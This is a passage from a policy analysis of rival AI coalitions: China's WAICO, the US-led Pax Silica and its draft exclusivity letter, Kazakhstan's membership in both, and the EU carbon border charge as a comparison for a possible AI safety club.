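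WAICO's public record since July consists mainly of new signatures. By December 2026, no standard, training course or grant in its own name had become widely known. Treaty organisations often spend their first months hiring staff and agreeing on procedures, so this lack of visible output is weak evidence about what WAICO will do later. Blablová sees WAICO, for now, as a way to group work China was already doing with individual countries. Evidence against her view would have to be something WAICO produced that China could not have arranged directly with Senegal or Laos.

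### How a club with a safety test would compete

China has binding AI rules at home but does not ask WAICO's members to adopt comparable ones. A state deciding whether to join a demanding club therefore has an alternative that requires almost nothing of it.

This is less damaging to the club than it first appears, because WAICO has no known rule against joining other groups. Any exclusivity would have to come from the club or from informal pressure. Without it, the share of the rival's offer that a member gives up (*λ*) is 0, and the state can join the club and remain in WAICO.

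The Chinese offer still limits how strict the club can be. With *λ* at 0, a state will accept any standard that costs less than *a*, the extra value of the club's access. In the earlier invented example, if free models and Chinese engineers reduce *a* from 10 to 6, the highest cost the state will accept also falls from 10 to 6. A club that wanted a standard costing 8 would then lose this state, even with no political conditions.

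Chinese training could have the opposite effect. Many governments would find a safety standard expensive to meet because they have nobody who can test a model. If Chinese courses taught these governments' officials to test models, meeting the standard would cost less, and China would in effect have subsidized their entry into an American-led club. Courses that taught officials only how to use Kimi or Qwen would not lower that cost.

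Requiring a club's members to leave WAICO would achieve very little for safety, because a state that left could still download the same models and send people to the same courses. It would lose its seat on the Council and whatever Beijing withdrew as punishment. For a country like Indonesia, the punishment could be the larger loss, and leaving would force the public choice between Washington and Beijing that such countries try to avoid. Requiring members to test every model they use, including Chinese ones, would do more for safety without forcing that choice.

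Because WAICO gives nearly everything to everyone, it has little to take away from a member that behaves badly. If its Council agreed on good safety rules, it would have to rely on persuasion to enforce them.

Standards could bring the two groups together or keep them apart. The chair's statement recommends that countries recognise each other's standards. If WAICO developed a rigorous test for cyberattack risks, a club could accept its results, and a Brazilian laboratory could then certify a model for both. But if WAICO's members recognised a weak test and ignored the club's, a developer could choose the easier certificate and sell in dozens of countries. Blablová thinks WAICO could improve safety worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models.

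### Did American exclusion create WAICO?

If China founded WAICO because the United States had shut it out, a club that excluded more states would probably strengthen WAICO. Critics cannot blame exclusion for WAICO's existence, however, if China would have founded it anyway.

Chinese leaders often talk about exclusion. In Shanghai, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The chair's statement calls for stable supply chains and fair competition for companies from all countries, which sounds like a complaint about export controls. According to MP-IDSA, China also has a practical motive, because foreign partners give its developers varied data and places to test their models, which offsets some of the effects of the controls. The timing is also consistent with a response to the controls, since the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips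 in October 2022, a year before the Initiative.

But China also built its own forums even when others included it in theirs. It launched the Initiative in October 2023, weeks before it attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. Basu traces the policy to Beijing's discomfort with American-led internet governance in the 1990s. China spread its influence first by exporting networks and equipment, then by promoting its own rules at the UN. Basu expects WAICO to help China build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. The 37 states on SESEC's list hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly.

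The Trump administration cut the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and left the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, two groups that work on digital rights and cyber skills. Basu sees this as an opening for China. Leaving these groups did not exclude China from anything, so the episode supports the view that WAICO is a bid for influence more than the view that it is a response to exclusion.

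Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, writes in the CEIAS article that an organisation that trains officials, writes standards and brings governments together can gradually change what they regard as normal practice. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information more acceptable, and he wants Europe to take Serbia's membership as a warning. He concedes that China's leadership is so far more an ambition than a fact. Past experience suggests some limits to China's influence. MP-IDSA reports that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines bought Chinese digital technology but drew on their own traditions and on EU and UN proposals when they wrote their rules.

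The remaining explanation is that WAICO meets a need. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a third of humanity is still offline and that developing countries receive very little of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors put into AI. In the published speech, *Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" and called WAICO the "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

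Chinese state media made Guterres's support sound more specific than it was. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that every nation needs a seat at the table, but leaves out the next sentence in the UN's text, where he says that the table already exists in the form of the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He also asked for common approaches to testing and for the protection of human rights, and announced that he would soon propose a Global Fund for AI. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026), he told China's foreign minister the same day that the UN was ready to support WAICO. He seems to want WAICO to support the UN's efforts, and he has not endorsed it as a place to write the world's AI rules.

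The members' need for help explains why they joined WAICO better than it explains why China created it. Lesotho has good reason to accept free training, whatever Beijing's motives are. China could have put the same money into the UN's network, where more than 20 countries have already nominated training centres. It chose to create an organisation based in Shanghai as well, which suggests that it wanted the influence that comes with hosting it.

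The evidence therefore suggests that China's project began as a bid for influence, gained a persuasive argument from American export controls and attracted members by offering help they lacked. Exclusion may also have affected the timing of the signing, which came five weeks after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Blablová thinks such sudden changes make China look like the more predictable partner. Five weeks is too short to negotiate a treaty, but the cutoff could have persuaded hesitant governments to sign.

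States turned away by an AI club could organise through WAICO, which would already have a council, a secretariat and a host government with a strong interest in making them a better offer. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's climate model, by contrast, countries outside the club cannot organise.

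## Pax Silica and the states that join both coalitions

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, on 25 June 2026, and three weeks later became a founding member of the China-led WAICO. In August, Reuters reported on a draft American letter warning that a state in a rival initiative could lose its place in Pax Silica. No AI safety club has yet forced a swing state to choose between the club and China, so this dispute is the closest available evidence on exclusive membership.

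### What members promise and what they get

The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, published in full by Australia's Department of Industry (2025), covers everything needed to make and run AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models.

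Signatories say they will reduce "excessive dependencies" and look for suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They also agree to coordinate against dumping and cooperate in enforcing their policies on sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. In return, they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology.

That is only a promise to try. The Declaration does not set a chip quota or waive export licences, so a new member still needs the same US permission for advanced chips. The UAE's easier access came from a separate decision by the US Commerce Department.

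The offer has little public money behind it so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system for verifying cargo that would start in Panama and could receive up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the Panama project put its estimated total funding at zero. American chips and private investment are presumably what attract most members.

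The Declaration does not mention China, but Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of the initiative, has been open about the aim of countering it. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that members could together "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad, by denying China the chance to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors. But the Declaration does not prohibit members from joining a Chinese-led organisation or buying Chinese technology. Each government can decide which of its dependencies are excessive.

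Membership grew quickly. India joined in February 2026, a large group followed in June, and Italy joined in July. The European Commission signed for the EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two counts agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

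Critics cited by Bean call the coalition unfocused and non-binding, and say its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Since two of America's closest trading partners are not members, a country's absence does not show that it turned down the United States.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At a second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its first priority is "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation". According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories want "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI. They also plan to invest in data centres, widen access to computing power and explore joint exports of their AI technology.

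The regulatory news report *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. That fairly describes its emphasis, but the statement does not ban strict rules. A government could require safety tests before release and argue that customers and investors prefer tested products. The signatories say they want "secure and trusted" AI, but they don't commit to any test, and neither this statement nor the December Declaration uses the word "safety".

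When India joined Pax Silica in February, a US official promised "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and said that Washington would resist "burdensome regulations" with effects outside the country that wrote them, according to New India Abroad. The EU's AI Act is an obvious target because it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Yet the EU joined four months later without giving up the Act. A government can therefore join with or without a strict AI law.

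Pax Silica could make it harder to build a safety club later. If it gives a state American chips and investment without any safety test, the access a club offers adds less, and *a* in the participation rule falls. Free Chinese models have the same effect, but Pax Silica's competing offer comes from the United States, the club's most likely founder. Washington could avoid the problem by adding safety requirements to Pax Silica, though 35 governments have just endorsed a statement that favors the opposite approach.

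### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

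The baseline is a shared definition of what members should protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms, where members worry about disruption, "hostile control" and leaked data. The ten governments also proposed five working groups:

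- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The last group could in principle discuss model safety, but the concerns set out in the declaration are about security: theft, illicit transfer and hostile control. The group would not obviously discuss a model that is well guarded by its company but helps a user build a biological weapon.

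The declaration also imposes no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Members would have to agree on any such measures later. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* nevertheless accused the signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain.

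Fewer governments signed as the texts became more specific. The June statement had 35 signatories, the founding Declaration had 25, and ten governments signed in San Francisco. Some of the drop may reflect who was invited, because the ten met at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". But none of the ten belongs to WAICO, so they would have less to give up if Pax Silica became exclusive, and any such change would probably start with them.

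### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and its government hopes AI will make the economy more efficient and become an export industry. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, concludes that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev made a similar case in Shanghai, saying no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

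The American contribution is easier to see. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first was late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Google Cloud has agreed to run a node in Astana, the capital. The two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, were adapted from models whose weights Meta published.

The largest project is a planned $10 billion data-centre site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city in Kazakhstan. In June 2026 the country's AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements for it with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will run 100,000 advanced chips. He signed the Pax Silica Declaration that month, and Kazakhstan also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and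 AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026).

China also supplies parts of Kazakhstan's AI system, though RUSI found the full extent harder to establish. At the Shanghai conference in July, Tokayev stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second. RUSI notes that hosts settle such arrangements in advance. Beijing evidently wanted to give him a prominent place, even though his government had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier.

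### The draft letter

According to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026), Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a note to governments seeking wider access to American technology. The Times of Central Asia reported that the draft was addressed to the 35 signatories of the June statement and warned that taking part in a competing initiative could jeopardise a state's place in the American coalition.

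The draft called for governments to make a "conscious choice". Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes one line from it: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft also described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

The Declaration does not commit its signatories to stay out of other groups. It had only 25 signatories, so at least ten of the 35 addressees had not signed it. The State Department was therefore preparing to reinterpret the text as requiring exclusivity, though governments had signed it on looser terms. A government thinking of joining a future safety club would want to know whether the club's terms could be reinterpreted in the same way.

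There is no public confirmation that Washington ever sent the letter. The copy that Reuters described was undated and officials could still change it, and the State Department declined to comment. It might have been a serious plan, or a trial balloon, as Eurasianet called it. Either way, Kazakhstan learned of the threat from the press and had time to react:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June | Kazakhstan signs the Pax Silica Declaration |
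| 16 July | Kazakhstan signs the WAICO agreement |
| 14 August | Reuters reports the draft letter |
| 18 August | The Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agree in Beijing to expand cooperation on AI |
| Several weeks later | Tokayev criticises the use of AI for "geopolitical confrontation and pressure" |
| 2 October | Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's local company sign an initial agreement to build a data centre |
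| 15 November | Ten Pax Silica members, without Kazakhstan, sign the San Francisco Declaration |

Tokayev made his criticism in an interview with Xinhua, where he also said that his approach to WAICO agreed with Beijing's. The Times of Central Asia cautions that nobody has established a direct connection between his remarks and the letter. The science agreement came only four days after the Reuters report, so officials had almost certainly prepared it earlier. Neither the remarks nor the agreement proves defiance, but Kazakhstan did not announce that it was reconsidering either membership, and in late October RUSI still counted it in both.

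The October agreement with Firebird is more informative, because it came seven weeks after the press reported the threat. Business with an American developer continued while Kazakhstan remained in WAICO. But the agreement is only initial, and Washington could still refuse or delay the export licences for the chips.

Kazakhstan's absence from San Francisco is weak evidence of punishment, because 15 of the 25 signatories of the founding Declaration were missing from the list, including Italy and the EU, and Kazakhstan had joined much later than the founders. A US-led working group open to every member except Kazakhstan would be much stronger evidence.

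### Uzbekistan's approach from the other side

Uzbekistan took the two steps in the opposite order, signing the WAICO agreement on 16 July and then reportedly seeking entry to Pax Silica. RUSI found that Kazakhstan was the only WAICO member among Pax Silica's signatories as of late October, so Uzbekistan had not joined by then. Eurasianet reported in August that both Central Asian governments were pushing back against the American draft.

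Uzbekistan may be a better test than Kazakhstan, because Washington can keep out an applicant by doing nothing, while expelling a member is embarrassing and could lose the coalition access to that member's minerals. If Uzbekistan joins Pax Silica and stays in WAICO, the draft letter was probably a bluff. A refusal would be harder to interpret unless Washington gave WAICO as the reason, since it might have other objections.

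### India, the UAE, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil

Most of the countries that both powers court have joined only one of the two groups:

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| India | Joined in February 2026; signed in San Francisco | Not a signatory |
| UAE | Member; signed in San Francisco | Not a signatory, but has an AI agreement with China |
| Kazakhstan | Joined in June 2026 | Founding signatory |
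| Uzbekistan | Reportedly seeking entry | Founding signatory |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil | Not signatories as of October 2026 | Founding signatories |

India signed a separate partnership with the United States on the day it joined. Helberg's summary, quoted by Asianet Newsable, closely resembles the June statement. In it, both sides promise rules that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". India gains a say in supply chains where it has something to sell. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Indian firms are among the ten largest suppliers of some of the power equipment that big data centres use, and it wants the Indian government to support more such firms.

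India also had less to lose on the Chinese side. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American export controls have left Chinese companies so short of chips and chipmaking equipment that they are filling gaps at home and giving up markets such as India. The participation rule's *r* was therefore already low for AI hardware, and India's choice is weak evidence of whether a country with a strong Chinese offer would accept exclusivity.

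The UAE presents its membership as economic policy. In *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, its foreign ministry describes the June statement as part of a commitment to a "trusted and inclusive" AI ecosystem, innovation and secure supply chains. Helberg gave a more political reason for valuing the relationship when he praised "the courage that they've demonstrated" during a trying time (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

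The UAE's position suggests a quieter way to deal with both powers. It has an AI agreement with China but has not joined the Chinese-led WAICO, so Washington has no second membership to object to. A rule against joining WAICO would not affect such bilateral ties. It would affect Kazakhstan, which cooperates with China openly, more than the UAE, which might be getting just as much from China.

Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil all signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. They may have declined Pax Silica, or Washington may never have invited them, as with Canada and Mexico. They may also have joined WAICO because it requires so little of its members. Without knowing which offers they had from the United States, we cannot say that they preferred China's.

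All three have something Pax Silica wants. Brazil has some of the world's largest reserves of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets. Indonesia mines more nickel than any other country, and Malaysia packages and tests a good share of the world's chips. If Washington invited them and accepted their WAICO membership, exclusivity would look much less likely to divide the world. If Washington required them to leave WAICO, it would have to offer enough to outweigh both the benefits they expect from Beijing and any punishment for leaving.

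### What the offers changed

Joining a coalition affects the blocs only if it changes what a country buys or how it behaves. The clearest change of supplier, G42's removal of its Huawei equipment, happened before Pax Silica existed. In that case, Washington wanted something specific, the reward was large, and Microsoft could check the result. Pax Silica contains only a general promise to reduce dependencies, with no large reward for keeping it and no similar check on the result. No member is known to have dropped a Chinese supplier because of Pax Silica.

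Kazakhstan was already using American chips, and in late 2024, a year before the Pax Silica summit, it was waiting for the licence for its first supercomputer. The Firebird agreements came in the same month it joined, so membership may have helped to secure them, or both may have followed from talks already under way. Either way, Kazakhstan added an American supplier without visibly removing a Chinese one.

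There is less evidence about security practice. Members have promised to enforce their policies on sensitive technology more strictly, and the San Francisco text gives them common definitions. But the text is only a few weeks old, and its signatories have not reported any new inspections, export rules or port restrictions resulting from it.

None of these countries appears to have tightened its AI safety rules to get access. Kazakhstan's AI law came into force on 18 January 2026, five months before the country joined Pax Silica and six months before it joined WAICO. Its Digital Code took effect on 12 July, too soon after the country joined Pax Silica for membership to have caused it. The EU already had its AI Act when it signed. The June statement suggests that if Pax Silica influences AI law at all, it will be towards lighter rules, though there is no clear example of that yet.

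These cases are not evidence for or against the hope that access will spread safety rules, because nobody asked these states to adopt any. They do show that states will join quickly when membership requires almost nothing of them, but a club that demanded licensing, testing and inspections would require much more.

### Chips, data centres and minerals

In this dispute, Washington demanded exclusivity. WAICO has no known rule against other memberships, and Beijing has not publicly asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica. This may reflect self-interest rather than principle, since China has fewer advanced chips to offer and benefits when states can deal with both sides. If Chinese chips became plentiful, Beijing might become more demanding too.

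Washington's leverage also varies along the supply chain and is strongest for chips. IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* explains that data centres have to replace their AI chips every few years, so buyers repeatedly need new licences. The United States could wait until Kazakhstan had finished building at Ekibastuz, then make access to the next generation of chips conditional on Kazakhstan leaving WAICO. By then, Kazakhstan would have spent heavily on buildings and power lines that are worth little without chips.

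For data centres, exclusivity can be narrower and easier to justify. An American supplier can insist that any building housing its chips contain no Chinese network equipment, as happened with G42. Kazakhstan could meet this condition at Ekibastuz, use Chinese equipment at another site and keep its seat in WAICO. Members can therefore address a real security concern without a diplomatic break.

Kazakhstan's mineral reserves give it bargaining power. They are a major reason the United States wanted it in Pax Silica, and IntelliNews notes that excluding it over WAICO would weaken the coalition's plan to diversify supplies. Analysts told RFE/RL (2026), the US-funded broadcaster, that Kazakhstan's government understands it can offer rare earths to both the West and the East. But minerals sold to one side are unavailable to the other. If American companies bought the mines or signed contracts for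 most of the output, China could lose the supply without anyone asking Kazakhstan to leave WAICO.

Ports and railways may become the hardest case. Kazakhstan lies on land routes between China and Europe, and much of its infrastructure serves trade with China. Helberg aims to deny Beijing transport corridors, which would hurt Kazakhstan far more than giving up a seat in Shanghai. The San Francisco Declaration already lists ports and transport networks among the assets to protect from hostile control, without specifying who is hostile.

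So far, states have been able to resist a general demand to choose sides, at least while that demand is only a draft. The G42 case shows that a company will give up a Chinese supplier when the United States makes a specific demand and can withhold something the company badly needs. Kazakhstan has not yet faced that kind of demand, but it probably would if a future export licence for Ekibastuz came with a condition about WAICO.

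## How Brazil, South Africa, India and China reacted to the EU carbon border charge

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have negotiated together at UN climate talks since 2009 as the BASIC group. All four sell carbon-intensive goods to Europe, and since 1 January 2026 the EU has charged for the carbon emitted in making them. The four governments jointly condemned the charge while each worked on a carbon price at home. The EU's condition resembles a safety club's in one respect, in that foreign producers get cheaper access to a market if they meet a standard. But the EU does not ask their governments to give up a rival's offer, which was the request in the draft letter to Kazakhstan.

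### How the charge works

European steelmakers have to hold allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit. If imports faced no similar cost, companies could move production abroad or lose customers to dirtier foreign steel, and the emissions would happen elsewhere. The European Commission gives this problem, called carbon leakage, as the reason for the EU's carbon border charge, CBAM.

Under CBAM, importers buy certificates, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The certificate price follows the auction price of EU allowances. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026 (European Commission, *Price of CBAM certificates*) and €82.32 in the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

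Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel, and making each tonne emitted 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This simplified example uses invented quantities and a certificate price of €80:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel | 1,000 × 2.2 | 2,200 tonnes |
| Certificates after adjusting for free EU allowances | 2,200 − 1,300 | 900 |
| Bill if the producer paid no carbon price at home | 900 × €80 | €72,000 |
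| Carbon price paid at home, at €20 a tonne | 2,200 × €20 | €44,000 |
| Certificates deducted | €44,000 ÷ €80 | 550 |
| Remaining bill | 350 × €80 | €28,000 |

The second row accounts for the reduction importers receive because European steelmakers still get many of their allowances free. The EU is phasing out the free allowances between 2026 and 2034, according to CMS's *CBAM implementation package published and proposals for future expansion*. Without free allowances, the charge on the same shipment would be €176,000 before any deduction for a carbon price paid in the exporting country.

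The deduction gives the exporting country's government a reason to introduce a carbon price. In the example, the producer and importer together pay €72,000 whether or not the country has one. Without a domestic carbon price, all of that money goes to Europe, whereas with one, €44,000 stays in the exporting country.

Under rules from November 2026, importers can deduct only the carbon price the producer actually paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation, even if the official price is higher (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). If the home government had given free allowances for 90 percent of the emissions, the producer would have paid €4,400 instead of €44,000, and the importer would still owe €67,600. The home price must also apply to goods sold domestically, so a tax only on exports to Europe would not qualify.

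Importers without usable emissions data must use default values, which can be expensive. In *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, Smith put the default charge on one type of Indian steel coil at €254.13 a tonne for the first quarter. An industry specialist quoted there thought real data could cut the charge to about a fifth of that. A fairly clean steel mill therefore benefits from measuring its emissions even if its government does nothing.

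### The timetable and the latest changes

The EU's carbon border charge began with a reporting period in October 2023. It now applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, and importers must hand them in by 30 September (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). Every foreign response up to December 2026 is therefore a reaction to expected payments.

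The EU has both loosened and extended the charge. It exempted importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes a year, which freed 90 percent of importers from the charge but still left it covering 99 percent of the emissions from iron, steel, aluminium and cement imports, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*. In June 2026, member states agreed to extend the charge to goods further down the supply chain from January 2028 (Carbon Pulse, *EU member states agree to extend CBAM to downstream sectors from 2028*, 2026). The Commission had proposed adding 180 such goods, according to the Council of the EU. The member states still have to agree the final text with the European Parliament.

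Another proposal could weaken the charge. The Commission's July 2026 review of emissions trading would give European industry more free allowances, according to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag. Importers would presumably get a larger matching reduction in the charge, leaving foreign governments with less to gain from pricing carbon themselves.

### Joint opposition at the UN, BRICS and the WTO

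BASIC objects mainly that Europe decided alone. Under the UN climate convention, richer countries are supposed to do more than poorer ones, but CBAM applies the same carbon price to a tonne of emissions from India as to one from Germany. It also raises the cost of selling to Europe for countries that are still industrialising. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) notes that CBAM comes on top of European rules on deforestation, corporate conduct and product standards, which exporters often experience as an increasingly restrictive set of demands.

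The BASIC countries tried to put unilateral trade measures on the formal agenda at the UN climate conferences of 2023 and 2024. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, India, speaking for the group, said such measures "risk becoming instruments of protectionism" (quoted in The Wire, *BRICS members oppose EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, call it discriminatory*). Governments there agreed to hold a series of dialogues on trade and climate, which allowed BASIC to discuss the charge but gave it no power to stop it.

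All four countries also belong to BRICS, a larger group of emerging economies that includes Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. BRICS leaders rejected carbon border charges at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025, according to S&P Global. BRICS environment ministers condemned them again on 18 August 2026, calling them "unilateral, punitive, discriminatory and protectionist" and contrary to international law (Outlook Business' *BRICS unanimously opposed the EU’s CBAM and similar carbon-linked trade barriers*).

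In 2023, China asked for a dedicated discussion at the World Trade Organization (WTO) of measures like CBAM. Indian officials considered a formal WTO complaint the same year, and South Africa's trade minister raised the possibility in 2024. Russia filed the first complaint in May 2025, and none of the four BASIC countries is known to have filed one since.

Threats of retaliation have also led to little so far. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, has said India would retaliate against European carbon charges, and China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in January 2026. Neither country is known to have imposed a tariff in response, but the dispute continues. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India at COP31* (2026) described growing global opposition weeks before the Commission published its purchasing timetable. Threats may become more credible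 once importers start paying in 2027.

### Carbon pricing at home

The four countries' carbon prices differ a good deal in design and in how far they have got:

| Country | Scheme | Coverage | Price or stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National emissions trading, open since 2021; extended in March 2025 | Power, then steel, cement and aluminium; about 60 percent of national emissions | Roughly 40 to 100 yuan a tonne (€5 to €12) during 2025; mostly free allowances |
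| India | Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, adopted in 2023; first binding targets in October 2025 | First targets for aluminium, cement, chlor-alkali chemicals, and pulp and paper | Trading planned to start in 2026 |
| Brazil | Carbon market law of December 2024 | Sites emitting more than 25,000 tonnes a year; farming exempt | Market due to launch in 2030 |
| South Africa | Carbon tax since June 2019 | Most emissions from burning fossil fuels and from industry | 308 rand a tonne (about €16) in 2026, before large tax-free allowances |

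China gave steel, cement and aluminium producers free allowances equal to their verified emissions for the first year. Their average carbon cost was therefore close to zero, and importers had almost nothing to deduct from the EU charge. Beijing has said it will gradually introduce absolute caps and some paid allowances. Producers would then pay more at home, and importers could deduct more in Europe.

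India sets each plant a target for emissions per unit of output. A plant that does better earns credits, and one that misses its target must buy them. The November rules accept this kind of system, and Haas reports that they name India's and China's schemes among those the EU recognises. But a plant that exactly meets its target buys no credits, so it has no carbon payment to deduct from the border charge, and its exports benefit only if they are cleaner.

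South Africa's basic tax-free allowance covers 60 percent of emissions, so its carbon tax averages at most about 123 rand (€6) per tonne emitted. Other allowances can reduce the tax further. Even €6 is a small fraction of the European carbon price, so most of the carbon payments on a shipment of South African steel would still go to Europe.

India has also tried to negotiate better terms. It concluded talks on a free trade agreement with the EU in January 2026 without winning an exemption from CBAM. The EU promised to extend to India any flexibility it gave another country, and to cooperate on recognising Indian carbon prices. The promise of flexibility may be worth little. According to *CBAM turns inward*, an October 2026 commentary by Moreschi and Medinilla, the reform now under negotiation would explicitly limit exemptions through trade agreements.

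### How much of this CBAM caused

Moreschi and Medinilla believe that the prospect of a deduction has encouraged carbon pricing abroad, including in Brazil, China and Türkiye, and they cite an academic study of this effect. Both work at a European think tank that often criticises how CBAM treats developing countries, so they have no obvious reason to overstate its benefits. In November, *CBAM als Wendepunkt* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, also described the charge as moving states around the world to act.

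CBAM did not give any of these governments the idea of carbon pricing. South Africa's carbon tax took effect two years before the Commission proposed CBAM in July 2021. In 2016, China had named steel, building materials and non-ferrous metals as future parts of its carbon market, and its power companies began trading two days after the Commission's proposal. Brazil's 2009 climate law already provided for a carbon market, and India had been running a trading scheme for energy savings since the early 2010s.

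CBAM could still have affected how quickly the countries moved and which industries they chose. China's first extension of its carbon market covered steel, cement and aluminium, all covered by CBAM, and left chemicals, paper and aviation for later. This looks like a response to Europe, but the three industries are also very large emitters, and China sells hardly any cement to the EU. India's first binding emissions targets fit that explanation less well, because they left out iron and steel, which make up most of India's exports covered by CBAM, and included paper, which CBAM does not cover.

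Officials and their advisers have been open about adapting to the charge. South Africa's Treasury cited border charges when it planned the second phase of its carbon tax. In China, *EU CBAM Policy Progress and Prospects* (2026), a report by the research group iGDP, recommended a joint system across ministries for proving what companies have paid for carbon, and talks with the EU on standards for carbon credits. *EU CBAM Draft Rules on Carbon Price Paid in a Third Country* (2026), by the Indian law firm ELP, examined how the draft deduction rules fit India's scheme. These examples show European rules shaping how other countries measure and document emissions, but none proves that a government would have had a weaker carbon price without CBAM.

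Low carbon prices are the best reason to doubt that the EU charge has a large effect. A government that only wanted to keep the money at home would move its effective carbon price towards Europe's, at least for industries that export there. South Africa, India and China have started pricing carbon, but their prices are far below Europe's, and Brazil has no carbon market yet. These governments may raise their prices once the charge has to be paid, but they also have to consider steel and cement sold at home, where a higher carbon price brings no deduction from the EU charge.

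CBAM probably sped up existing plans and made emissions accounting more similar across countries. It is hard to say how much faster those plans moved, because nobody can observe what China or Brazil would have done without it. In the terms used for bloc consolidation, this is regulatory convergence, but much more in accounting methods than in the cost of polluting.

### Why no rival carbon bloc formed

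The BASIC countries have opposed the charge for years, repeating much of the same language, but they have not become a trading bloc. They have no common carbon price or joint tariff against Europe, and they have not left the WTO or the UN climate talks in protest. BRICS set up a partnership on carbon markets in 2024 that could eventually produce separate standards, but it has not yet created a shared market that would let a steelmaker ignore Europe's rules.

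BRICS has trouble agreeing on other matters too. Its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement in May 2026 because they disagreed about the Iran war, according to a report quoted in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). Condemning CBAM is easier, since the members give up little by doing so and don't have to adopt a policy.

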